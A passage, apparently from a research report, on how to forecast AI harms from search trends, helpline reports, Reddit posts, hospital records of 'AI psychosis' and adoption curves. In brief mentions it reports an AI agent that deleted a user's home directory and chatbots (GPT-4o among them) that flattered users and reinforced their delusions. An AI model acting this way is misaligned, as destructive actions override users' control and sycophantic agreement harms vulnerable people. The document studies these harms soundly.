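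Google launched a new model that September, which used about 160 search queries. Cook and colleagues report that its correlation with the CDC's figures during the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original. But Google had used data from that wave to build the new model, so the higher correlation is weak evidence of how well it would track the next unexpected outbreak.

In the 2012–13 season, Google Flu Trends' new model estimated a peak of 10.6% of doctor's visits, compared with the CDC's figure of 6.1%. Its total excess for the season was 2.7 times too high. It also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the CDC's data did, then peaked three weeks late. Google recalibrated the model again for the following season, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. *Social media*,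 an article on outbreak surveillance, attributes the overestimates partly to searches prompted by news about influenza and partly to searches by people with similar illnesses.

Correlation did little to reveal these errors. Olson and colleagues found that even in 2012–13, the Google series accounted for 90% of the weekly variation in the CDC's figures. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so it can be high even when an estimate is far too high every week.

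### Combining searches with official data

The repair was to stop using searches alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* describes a model that adds searches to a forecast made from past official figures. In simplified form:

$$y_t = \mu + \sum_j a_j \, y_{t-j} + \sum_i b_i \, x_{i,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

The first sum uses official influenza figures y from earlier weeks, and the second uses this week's volume x for each search. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero, which removes searches that add nothing useful. Analysts refit the model as new official figures arrive, so a search that has started to follow the news gradually loses influence, though the first news-driven surge can still distort the estimate. ARGO was twice as accurate as a method that combined Flu Trends' estimates with past official data.

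The first sum alone can serve as the baseline forecast, and searches are worth including only if they improve on it. Suppose the last three official figures were 2.0%, 2.4% and 2.9%. Extending that growth of about 20% a week gives 3.5% for the current week. If a search model gives 3.9% and the true figure is 3.6%, including searches has made the estimate worse, even though searches rose along with the illness. A fair comparison would average the errors over many weeks.

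### Do searches about an AI harm come before the harm?

A researcher can test whether searches lead or follow cases by shifting one series against the other. If S is the number of searches and C the number of cases, the correlation at a shift of k weeks is

$$r(k) = \text{corr}(S_{t-k}, C_t)$$

If it is highest at k = 2, searches tend to move two weeks before cases, and if it is highest at a negative k, they tend to follow cases.

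Olson and colleagues ran this test for New York City. In the 2009–10 season, Google's series accounted for 51% of the variation in emergency visits in the same week, but 89% of the variation three weeks later. The following season, the best match had Google's series running a week late, so anyone expecting three weeks' warning would have been badly wrong.

With AI harms, this test can easily produce a false lead. Two series that both grow will correlate at almost any shift, and nearly everything to do with AI has been growing. Comparing week-to-week changes instead of totals reduces this problem. Researchers also need the date each harm happened. If they dated driverless-car incidents by when the incidents entered the record, sometimes months late, searches made on the day of a crash would appear to predict it.

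News coverage is harder to deal with. Suppose a newspaper publishes a story about chatbots and delusions. Searches jump that day, and two weeks later more families bring relatives to clinics because they read the story. Searches would lead clinic visits by two weeks even if the number of people with delusions hadn't changed. A better test is to forecast cases from past cases and past news coverage, then add searches and check whether the errors shrink in weeks not used for fitting. Comparing regions can also help, since a national story raises searches everywhere, while a group of students making fake nudes of their classmates affects one town.

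Most AI harms lack the data needed to do this. Google fitted its model to 128 weeks of official influenza figures from each region, but a forecaster studying chatbot delusions has no weekly count of cases. Without one, an analyst can see that searches have doubled but can't convert that into a number of people harmed. Abraham and colleagues used search data more modestly, to adjust their counts of deepfake incidents.

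The choice of search terms matters too. Few people would have typed "AI psychosis" before the press began using the phrase, so searches for it start near zero and mostly follow publicity. Searches that describe an experience may be more reliable. Cook and colleagues found that in 2009, searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the illness when searches about complications did not. An AI equivalent might be a search for how to get a relative to stop talking to a chatbot. Such searches are probably rare, and some of the people affected will ask the chatbot instead of a search engine.

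### Requests to remove faked images

Someone who asks for help has usually decided that something is wrong, so a request is stronger evidence of harm than a search. Report Remove is a British service for people under 18 who want nude or sexual images of themselves taken off the internet, or blocked before anyone posts them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs it with Childline, a helpline for children. In 2025 the service received 397 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was faked, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). It received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026.

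If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the annual total will more than double. IWF's analysts judged the imagery illegal in 268 of these reports in the first half of the year, up from 221 in all of 2025. So the increase doesn't come only from reports of imagery that isn't illegal.

But "faked" is the child's own judgement, and it covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children have been able to select it only since 2025, so there are no earlier figures. If the option appeared partway through that year, the 397 covers less than twelve months and the growth is smaller than it seems.

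Use of the whole service has also been growing quickly. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* counts 1,894 reports of all kinds in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, and 21% of them involved faked imagery. At that share, 420 reports of faked imagery would imply about 2,000 reports overall. If the service received that many in the first half of 2026, growing use could account for the entire rise.

That would be more reports in six months than in all of 2025, but it is possible. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* shows that reports of sexual extortion to the same service had also passed their 2025 total. Extortion is an imperfect comparison, because some offenders now threaten children with fake images. It would be better to compare reports of fake images with reports that involve neither fakes nor extortion.

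### Awareness, stigma and capacity

Some of the growth in Report Remove could have come from publicity. IWF worked with police to refer more children to the service and produced material for schools, and it thinks these efforts probably contributed to the rise in 2025. Anglia Ruskin University's *Talk about awkward*, an evaluation of an earlier IWF campaign, treats a 44% increase in reports in 2024 as a sign that more people knew about the service. Wider awareness makes victims more likely to report, so reports can rise even if the number of victims stays the same.

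Publicity can also attract people who have nothing to report. According to Third Sector Awards' *Think Before You Share*, the agency behind a later campaign counted 302 visits to Report Remove while the campaign ran, 77% more than the year before. IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* instead describes a 77% rise in reports. An analyst would need to find out whether the figure refers to visits or reports, since a teenager who clicks on an advertisement may just be curious.

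Stigma stops some victims from asking for help at all. Children who speak to Childline about fake images are often frightened and ashamed, according to a manager at the charity that runs it. Report Remove lets them stay anonymous, which probably helps, but its users are not typical of the children in AI-made abuse images, since most are boys and the AI-generated images that IWF analysts find most often show girls. If girls became more willing to use the service, the number of reports could rise sharply with no change in the harm. One child can also file several reports, which further complicates the count.

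A service can also run out of capacity. Suppose a crisis line can answer 500 calls a week, and demand rises from 400 to 800. The number of answered calls rises by only 25%, although demand has doubled. If the line then hires enough staff to answer everyone, its count jumps by 60% in a week when demand hasn't changed. Counting attempted calls and waiting times would reveal the increase in demand, but many callers who can't get through will try again, so attempts overstate the number of people calling.

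Crisis line staff may also record suicidal thoughts without asking about chatbots. When they start asking, the number of recorded chatbot cases will rise from zero, much as reports of faked images rose when Report Remove added its new option. Asking the same question each month and tracking the share of callers who mention a chatbot would be more useful than tracking the raw number.

Support groups for people harmed by chatbots start with a backlog of past cases. If 300 people have already been harmed when a group opens, and they discover it gradually over the next year, membership will grow every month even if nobody new is harmed. Asking members when their problems began, instead of counting when they joined, would separate old cases from new ones. Counts for the most recent months would still need a correction for reporting delay.

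### What Reddit posts add

People also describe harms in public without asking any service for help. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines such accounts on Reddit. The team, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 Reddit forums. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about AI harms and summarised each one. It then extracted the main topics from the summaries, merged similar ones and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

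User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of the posts, and much of it was routine complaints about products. AI errors and fabrications accounted for 16% and psychological distress for 14%, and a post could belong to several categories. Some subcategories were more specific than those in expert lists of AI risks. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Posts about AI agents acting beyond users' control rose steeply in early 2026. In one, a user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away.

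Rowe and colleagues checked the model's work at each stage. Two researchers reviewed 100 posts, half of which the model had labelled as harms. Of the posts it had labelled as harms, 70% described an AI harm, which implies that about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it selected overall did not. They also report that the model found 97% of the harm posts in this sample, but that figure is too high for the full collection. In the sample, the model wrongly rejected about one of 50 posts. The full collection contains up to nine rejected posts for every selected one, so at the same error rate the model could have missed around 100,000 harm posts and found only about 80% of them. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single post.

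Sorting posts into categories was harder to check. In a sample of 60 posts, 89% of the model's labels were correct, but the two researchers initially agreed on only 72%. Rowe and colleagues also warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The data include fears as well as experiences, because a post about a hypothetical harm counts if the writer is clearly distressed. A forecaster counting incidents would have to separate the two.

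The rise in harm posts that Rowe and colleagues report over the 18 months is hard to interpret because of how they chose the forums. They took the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period, and then collected older posts from the same forums. A forum where people discussed AI harms heavily in 2025 and then lost interest would be less likely to qualify, so this method would produce some upward trend even if complaints across Reddit as a whole had stayed level. Choosing forums based on the first two months would bias the trend downward, so a fair test needs a fixed sample drawn from all forums.

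### Which of these signals have a proven lead time?

Rowe and colleagues found that the effects of product changes such as the withdrawal of GPT-4o were visible in Reddit posts within days. Among these sources, this is the best evidence that signs of an AI harm can appear quickly, but the users were already grieving when they wrote, so it shows a short reporting delay rather than advance warning. The researchers also defined the grief category after collecting all 18 months of posts, so someone monitoring Reddit in August 2025 would have had to recognise the grief without their list of categories. They built that list from the most common topics, so it could have left out a harm that only a few people had mentioned.

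Rowe and colleagues leave the question of whether users' worries predict later harm to future research. Report Remove could plausibly give early warning about faked images, since children can ask for help while someone is still threatening them. But it began counting faked images only in 2025, which is too recent to compare its counts with a later rise in surveys or crime figures. The evidence that searches give faster warning comes from influenza, and even there Google's advantage was mostly that it published its figures sooner. Crisis lines and support groups might pick up chatbot harms early if they record when each problem began.

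Researchers could start testing these sources now by fixing the list of forums, search terms and helpline questions in advance and publishing a forecast from each source every few months. Once a representative survey had measured the same harm several times, they could check whether those forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based only on earlier survey results.

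## When do individual case reports show that an AI system is causing harm?

A clinical case report is a doctor's published account of one patient. It usually contains far more detail than a complaint or a Reddit post, but on its own it can rarely show that an AI system caused an illness. It comes closest when doctors can test for the cause. PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* describes a man who consulted ChatGPT, began a health experiment, and then developed hallucinations and paranoia. The cause was bromide poisoning. A blood test can confirm this without any comparison to other patients, so only ChatGPT's role is open to doubt.

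Most cases of what the press calls "AI psychosis" are harder to judge. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through hallucinations or delusions (fixed false beliefs). In these cases, long conversations with a chatbot appear to have started or strengthened a delusion, but no blood test can distinguish such a delusion from any other.

### From a warning to the first patients

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. In *The Parallel Consultation*'s summary, the conversations feel real but the technology is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard's 2025 follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, was subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* reported dozens of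 potential cases since spring 2025. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, had treated 12 of these patients in hospital and three in an outpatient clinic.

Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, reports that a 2025 preprint predicted the number of cases of psychosis linked to AI was "only set to rise", based on how common psychosis is and on ChatGPT's 5.24 billion visits in a single month. But with so many more users, the number of cases would probably have risen even if AI had caused none of them.

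The published cases nearly always include another possible cause. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that a chatbot could help her digitally resurrect a dead sibling. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* reports that she was taking prescribed stimulants and had been awake for 36 hours. Either can bring on psychosis. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists reported cases alongside each person's earlier vulnerabilities, including the case of a 41-year-old man who was taking hormone supplements and hardly sleeping. Drugs had made him psychotic before, and *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) concludes that this episode was also substance-induced psychosis.

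*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before her parents took her to hospital. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, confusion that came and went, and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors tested extensively for a physical illness.

More case reports wouldn't show how often such cases occur, because doctors choose which patients to write about and rarely choose ordinary ones.

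### What hospital records add

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They then searched the hospital's records to count cases among everyone treated there, and Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*.

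The researchers looked for AI-related words in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the notes to remove irrelevant matches. Of 215,712 people who had received mental health care, 73 remained. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had made psychosis worse in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes.

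In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified symptoms that the patient already had. In six, it had become the object of the patient's delusions. It seemed to have set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and one case fitted no category. Most of the patients had been in psychiatric care before. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

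Even so, 17 of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the harmless users and 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI without using it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. The way doctors take notes could also explain part of the difference. Someone who has been a patient for ten years has a much longer file than a new patient, so it is more likely to mention harmless AI use. This would raise the share of long-term patients in the harmless group.

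The 0.013% is easy to misread because it is a share of all mental health patients, although only those with a psychosis diagnosis could count as cases. If, hypothetically, one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder, the cases would make up 0.26% of patients with such disorders. Bergson and colleagues say their estimate agrees with OpenAI's figures on users in distress, but those figures describe conversations in a single week, so the agreement does little to support the estimate.

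A team at Aarhus University in Denmark had already done a similar search, summarised in the university's *New research*. The search covered the psychiatric services of a region with about 1.4 million people.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Words searched | "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings | A list of AI-related words |
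| Who could count as a case | Any patient | Patients with a psychosis diagnosis |
| Harm counted | Any worsening of mental health | Worsening psychosis |
| Cases | 38, of which 11 involved delusions | 28 |
| Share of all patients | 0.07% (delusions 0.02%) | 0.013% |

The two rates for delusions are within a factor of two, which is close for studies with such different rules. But both depend on what doctors happened to write down, because neither hospital system asked every patient about chatbots. Only 126 of the Danish patients had a note containing any of the search terms. If one in five had used a chatbot, doctors recorded it for about 1% of those users. The Danish notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

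### Did GPT-4o make the problem worse?

Of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, 24 date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. That model later became known for sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Bergson and colleagues point out the coincidence but say their study can't establish a cause.

Growth in use can account for the whole pattern. OpenAI announced in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. As noted earlier, it had 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. Suppose it averaged 100 million over the 17 months of the study before GPT-4o's release and 500 million over the 23 months after it. That gives 1.7 billion user-months before the release and 11.5 billion after it:

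$$\frac{11.5}{1.7 + 11.5} \approx 87\%$$

If the harm rate never changed, about 24 of the 28 cases (87%) would fall after the release. That matches the number at Vanderbilt exactly, but this is partly luck, because the averages are rough and describe users worldwide, not in Tennessee.

This doesn't rule out that GPT-4o increased harm. If the model had doubled the harm rate, about 26 of the 28 cases would have come after its release, and chance could easily explain a difference of two from the observed count. Press coverage in 2025 may also have led more doctors to ask about chatbots, which would raise the later count regardless of the model. Patients seen after the release may not have been using GPT-4o either, since the notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases.

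### How many cases would arise by coincidence?

In a 2019 review of international studies, the epidemiologist Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated the background rate of psychotic disorders at about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, according to Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. If those users are typical of the people in the review, the expected number of new cases among them is

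$$900{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{27}{100{,}000} = 243{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

At the background rate of psychosis, nearly 4,700 ChatGPT users would develop it every week even if the product had no effect. Some published estimates of that rate are closer to 50 per 100,000, which would almost double the figure. The dozens of cases reported in the press are far too few to show that anything unusual is happening.

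Most of those 4,700 people would not have been talking to ChatGPT all day, and the cases that worry doctors usually involve heavy use. But heavy use is also more common among people at risk of psychosis. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 950 Americans aged 18 to 25, the ages when psychosis often begins, and used a screening questionnaire to identify those at raised risk. This group was no more likely than the rest to have tried AI, but 22% of its AI users used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the other AI users.

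If 22% of the 243,000 people who become psychotic each year were already using ChatGPT several times a day before they fell ill, about 53,000 cases a year would occur among these heavy users by coincidence.

Coincidental cases can also hide a real effect. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5%, it would cause about 12,000 extra cases a year. But a hospital that normally sees 100 first episodes a year would see at most 5 more, and its total already varies by about 10 from year to year.

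### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have a similar difficulty with side effects. They receive reports from patients and doctors, but often don't know how many people took the drug or how many would have fallen ill without it. One of their tools, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), can be calculated without knowing how many people used a product. An analyst checks whether a complaint makes up a larger share of reports about one product than of reports about other products.

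The calculation starts from a two-by-two table. These figures for complaints about chatbots are invented.

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 24 | b = 376 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | c = 32 | d = 1,568 | 1,600 |

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{24/400}{32/1{,}600} = \frac{6\%}{2\%} = 3$$

Delusions are three times as large a share of the complaints about Chatbot A. Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Sarah Davis proposed the usual thresholds for a signal in 2001, while working on British drug-safety reports. The PRR should be at least 2, there should be at least three reports, and a statistic called chi-squared should be at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce if the product and the complaint were unrelated. With N for the total number of reports and a standard correction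 for small samples, it is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{N\,(|ad - bc| - N/2)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

We would expect about 11 reports of delusions for Chatbot A by chance, but there are 24, and chi-squared is about 17. Chatbot A meets all three thresholds, so the analyst would flag it for investigation.

The flag could still be a false alarm. If a newspaper story about Chatbot A prompted 16 of the 24 delusion reports, the PRR without them would be 1.04, too low to raise a flag. Or suppose the company fixes a billing fault, and reports of other problems fall from 376 to 176. Delusions then make up 12% of the chatbot's reports and the PRR doubles to 6, although no user's mental health has changed.

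The PRR can also miss a real harm. If all chatbots feed delusions equally, each will have a PRR of about 1. An analyst could compare chatbots with search engines instead, but people may use the two for different reasons. In Buck and Maheux's survey, young people at higher risk were more likely to see a chatbot as a friend, a therapist or a romantic partner. A companion app could therefore attract more complaints about delusions just because of who chooses it.

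Hardly anyone collects the reports this method needs. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects, to mental health harms from AI. They also want experts to agree on a definition of a case. Morrin and colleagues collected 185 accounts from people who reported harm to themselves or someone close to them. Pairs of clinicians initially agreed only 71% of the time on whether delusions were present.

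Au Yeung and colleagues also consider whether "AI psychosis" should become a separate diagnosis. This might help doctors recognise cases they now miss, but the name implies a cause that nobody has established, and people may start to interpret their experiences through a label they first saw online. Recorded cases would also jump when doctors began using the diagnosis, as they do when a reporting form adds a new option.

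### What would make a causal claim stronger?

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out considerations for judging whether an association is causal. Several apply well to chatbots, including the requirement that a cause come before its effect. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. The chatbot can't have caused his illness, though it may have slowed his recovery.

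It is often less clear whether the psychosis or the chatbot use came first, because psychosis can develop over months and people may turn to a chatbot when they first feel that something is wrong. People's memories of the order are also unreliable. In Morrin and colleagues' collection, 86 accounts gave a date for the start of the harm. Most of these dates fell between April 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and September 2025. The survey would probably have produced a cluster in mid-2025 even without that update, because people tend to report recent events and the support group that gathered the accounts ran its survey from August 2025 to February 2026.

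Chat logs record when each message was sent, so researchers can use them to check whether a delusion first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's replies. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes a Stanford-led analysis of 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. To tell whether sycophancy contributed to the harm, researchers also need logs from unharmed users, because chatbots might flatter them just as much. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that will compare patients' logs with their treatment records.

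Heavier use of a harmful product should generally do more harm. In Buck and Maheux's survey, heavier chatbot users did have more symptoms, but use and symptoms were measured at the same time, so the symptoms may have led to the heavier use. For example, someone who can't sleep because a psychotic episode is beginning has more hours each night to spend with a chatbot.

Doctors investigating a drug reaction also check whether the patient improves after stopping the drug. This test is weak for chatbots, because a patient admitted to hospital usually loses access to the chatbot, starts medication and catches up on sleep in the same few days. A change that a company makes for all users at once would be more informative, since no patient's illness can have caused it. OpenAI made such a change when it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, but Vanderbilt had recorded only about one case a month since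 the model's release, too few to reveal a drop. Fifty hospitals of that size would record about 150 cases in three months, and a fall to 100 would be hard to attribute to chance.

Comparison groups matter most, and they have to include people without psychosis. All of Vanderbilt's groups consisted of psychotic patients, so the study can't show whether chatbot users are more likely to become ill. Researchers could instead ask new patients and similar healthy people how much they used chatbots before the patients' first symptoms. Buck and Maheux found heavy use among 22% of young people at raised risk and 10% of those at low risk. If a study of new patients and healthy people found the same percentages, the odds of heavy use would be about 2.5 times as high among the patients, but their existing vulnerability could explain the whole difference.

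To rule that out, researchers would have to measure people's risk first and then follow them as their chatbot use changed. At the background rate above, only about three new cases would occur in a year among 10,000 ordinary adults. A study of people already attending clinics for early signs of psychosis could be much smaller, though its results might not apply to everyone else.

Experiments have shown that chatbots can reinforce delusions, which is the suspected mechanism of harm. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reports that every version of ChatGPT in one test gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which all the models reinforced simulated users' delusions to some degree. Newer models may do better. Bergson and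 colleagues cite simulations in which the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. But none of these experiments measured how the replies affected real users.

### A rare effect, or a new object for old delusions?

Some researchers think chatbots have a rare effect that clinicians mostly fail to record. A preprint of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes AI psychosis as "an infrequent but real phenomenon". Doctors seldom ask about chatbots, and patients who admit to using one may not say what they told it. Østergaard, who took part in the Danish study, thinks the evidence is already strong enough to justify government regulation.

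Others suspect that people who were already ill have found a new subject for their delusions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built delusions around new technologies for over a century. The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis, but it never came, according to Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). When University of Michigan Health published *AI and psychosis*, the head of psychiatry at Michigan's academic medical center had not treated a case. Sakata's 15 patients in San Francisco don't contradict this, because a doctor known for his interest in the subject, in a city with many heavy users, will probably see more cases than most.

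The Vanderbilt records give some support to both views. Delusions about AI in patients with no recorded chatbot use were as common as psychosis that a chatbot made worse, which is what one would expect if AI were simply a new subject for delusions. But in 18 cases the notes describe a chatbot amplifying symptoms, and making an existing illness worse is also a harm. The evidence is weakest for the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, which rests on three patients at Vanderbilt and a few case reports in which the psychosis had other possible causes.

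These possibilities would affect hospital statistics differently, so a forecaster shouldn't combine them into one count. If chatbots only supply the subject of a delusion, the number of psychotic episodes won't change as use grows. If they amplify existing illness, roughly the same number of people will fall ill, but their episodes may last longer or lead to more hospital stays. First episodes will rise with use only if chatbots trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs. If hospitals asked every patient, including those without psychosis, they could compare how often users and non-users fall ill and how long they take to recover.

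## How far can an adoption curve predict the number of people exposed?

Hospital records can show roughly how often chatbots harm their users, but the number of people harmed also depends on how many users there will be. Market researchers usually forecast the number of users by fitting an adoption curve to a product's early figures. The curve is S-shaped because new products tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. Forecasters can tell very little from the early part of the curve about how many people will eventually use the product.

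### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The logistic curve is the simplest equation for an S:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN\left(1 - \frac{N}{m}\right)$$

N is the number of users at time t, m is the ceiling that N approaches, and k is the yearly growth rate while the product is still rare. Every user attracts others, but growth slows as N approaches m because the term in brackets shrinks towards zero. The number of users added per year is highest when N is half of m.

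The first users have nobody to imitate, so in 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt independently:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \left(p + \frac{qN}{m}\right)(m - N)$$

Here m − N is the number of people who could still adopt. Each year a fraction p of them start using the product on their own initiative, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. Another fraction, q × N/m, start because others already use it, and this fraction grows as the product spreads. When q dominates, adoption is mostly imitation (*The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, 2026). Setting p to zero gives the logistic curve again.

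For past products, mostly household goods, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. New adoption then peaks after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q} = \frac{\ln(0.38/0.03)}{0.03+0.38} \approx 6.2 \text{ years}$$

If 100 million people will eventually adopt, they join at a rate of 3 million a year at first. When adoption is fastest, 46 million have already joined and 11 million more are joining each year, over 9 million of them imitators. After 12 years, 91 million have joined.

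The Bass model counts everyone who has ever adopted, but AI companies usually publish the number of weekly or monthly users, which can fall when people lose interest. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) separates adoption from use by recording both whether a household has ever visited ChatGPT and how many seconds it spends there.

### Why early figures don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose a new companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, announces its user numbers once a year. The table shows two logistic curves those numbers might follow, the first with a growth rate of 0.72 and the second with 0.70.

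| Year | Users if the ceiling is 20 million | Users if the ceiling is 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 million | 0.10 million |
| 1 | 0.20 million | 0.20 million |
| 2 | 0.42 million | 0.40 million |
| 3 | 0.84 million | 0.81 million |
| 4 | 1.64 million | 1.63 million |
| 6 | 5.5 million | 6.5 million |
| 8 | 12 million | 24 million |
| 10 | 17 million | 71 million |
| 15 | 20 million | 190 million |

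For four years the curves differ by less than 3%, about the size of the rounding in many company announcements. The ceiling affects growth only through the term in brackets, which in year 4 is still 0.92 for the smaller app and 0.99 for the larger one, so a slightly higher growth rate for the smaller app offsets the difference.

Measuring adoption more often may not help predict where it will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken before that point couldn't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Early users may also behave differently from later ones, in which case their numbers hold no information about where growth will stop.

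Forecasts based on S-curves tend to put the slowdown too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the actual number was already at least ten times as high.

The Bass model can also underestimate the ceiling, m, when it is fitted to early data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, simulated products with known ceilings and found that the standard fitting method could underestimate m by 20% and overestimate q, the imitation coefficient, by 30%. They also refitted the model to 12 real innovations as more data arrived, and each 10% increase in the observed number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%.

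Fitted adoption curves have a known bias: the estimated ceiling often lies close to the latest count. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), a curve fitted to home solar installations has a ceiling of 118,600, only 6% above the latest count of 112,086. The paper concludes that growth is quickly approaching saturation. That may be right, since the fit places the fastest growth more than a year before the latest count, but the bias would also produce a ceiling this close to the count.

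According to *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, the estimates drift in opposite directions depending on whether the true curve is skewed left or right, so an analyst can't correct them by adding 20% to every ceiling. The usual error margins are of little help either, because Boswijk and Franses (2005) found in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model* that two standard versions of the method seriously overstate the precision of their estimates.

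Researchers disagree about how early in adoption the ceiling can be estimated. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports the view that no estimate made before the midpoint is trustworthy, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (2014) describes a way to estimate the ceiling earlier. Growth on a logistic curve accelerates fastest at 21% of the ceiling, so an analyst who identifies that point can estimate the ceiling by multiplying the current number of users by 4.7. This works only if the second half of the curve mirrors the first, and identifying the point requires much more detailed data than occasional, rounded user counts.

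An adoption curve can give a very good estimate of the final total once most of the growth has happened. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a curve to US crude oil produced by traditional methods and estimates the final total to within 2.8%, using data that cover 85% of the curve. A harm forecast made that late is of little use, because most of the people who will ever be exposed already have been.

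### ChatGPT's false ceiling

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. Growth between those dates was uneven, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken a slowdown in the middle for the top of the S-shaped adoption curve.

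Three equally spaced figures are enough to fix a logistic curve. If they are a, b and c, the ceiling is

$$m = \frac{b\,(ab + bc - 2ac)}{b^2 - ac}$$

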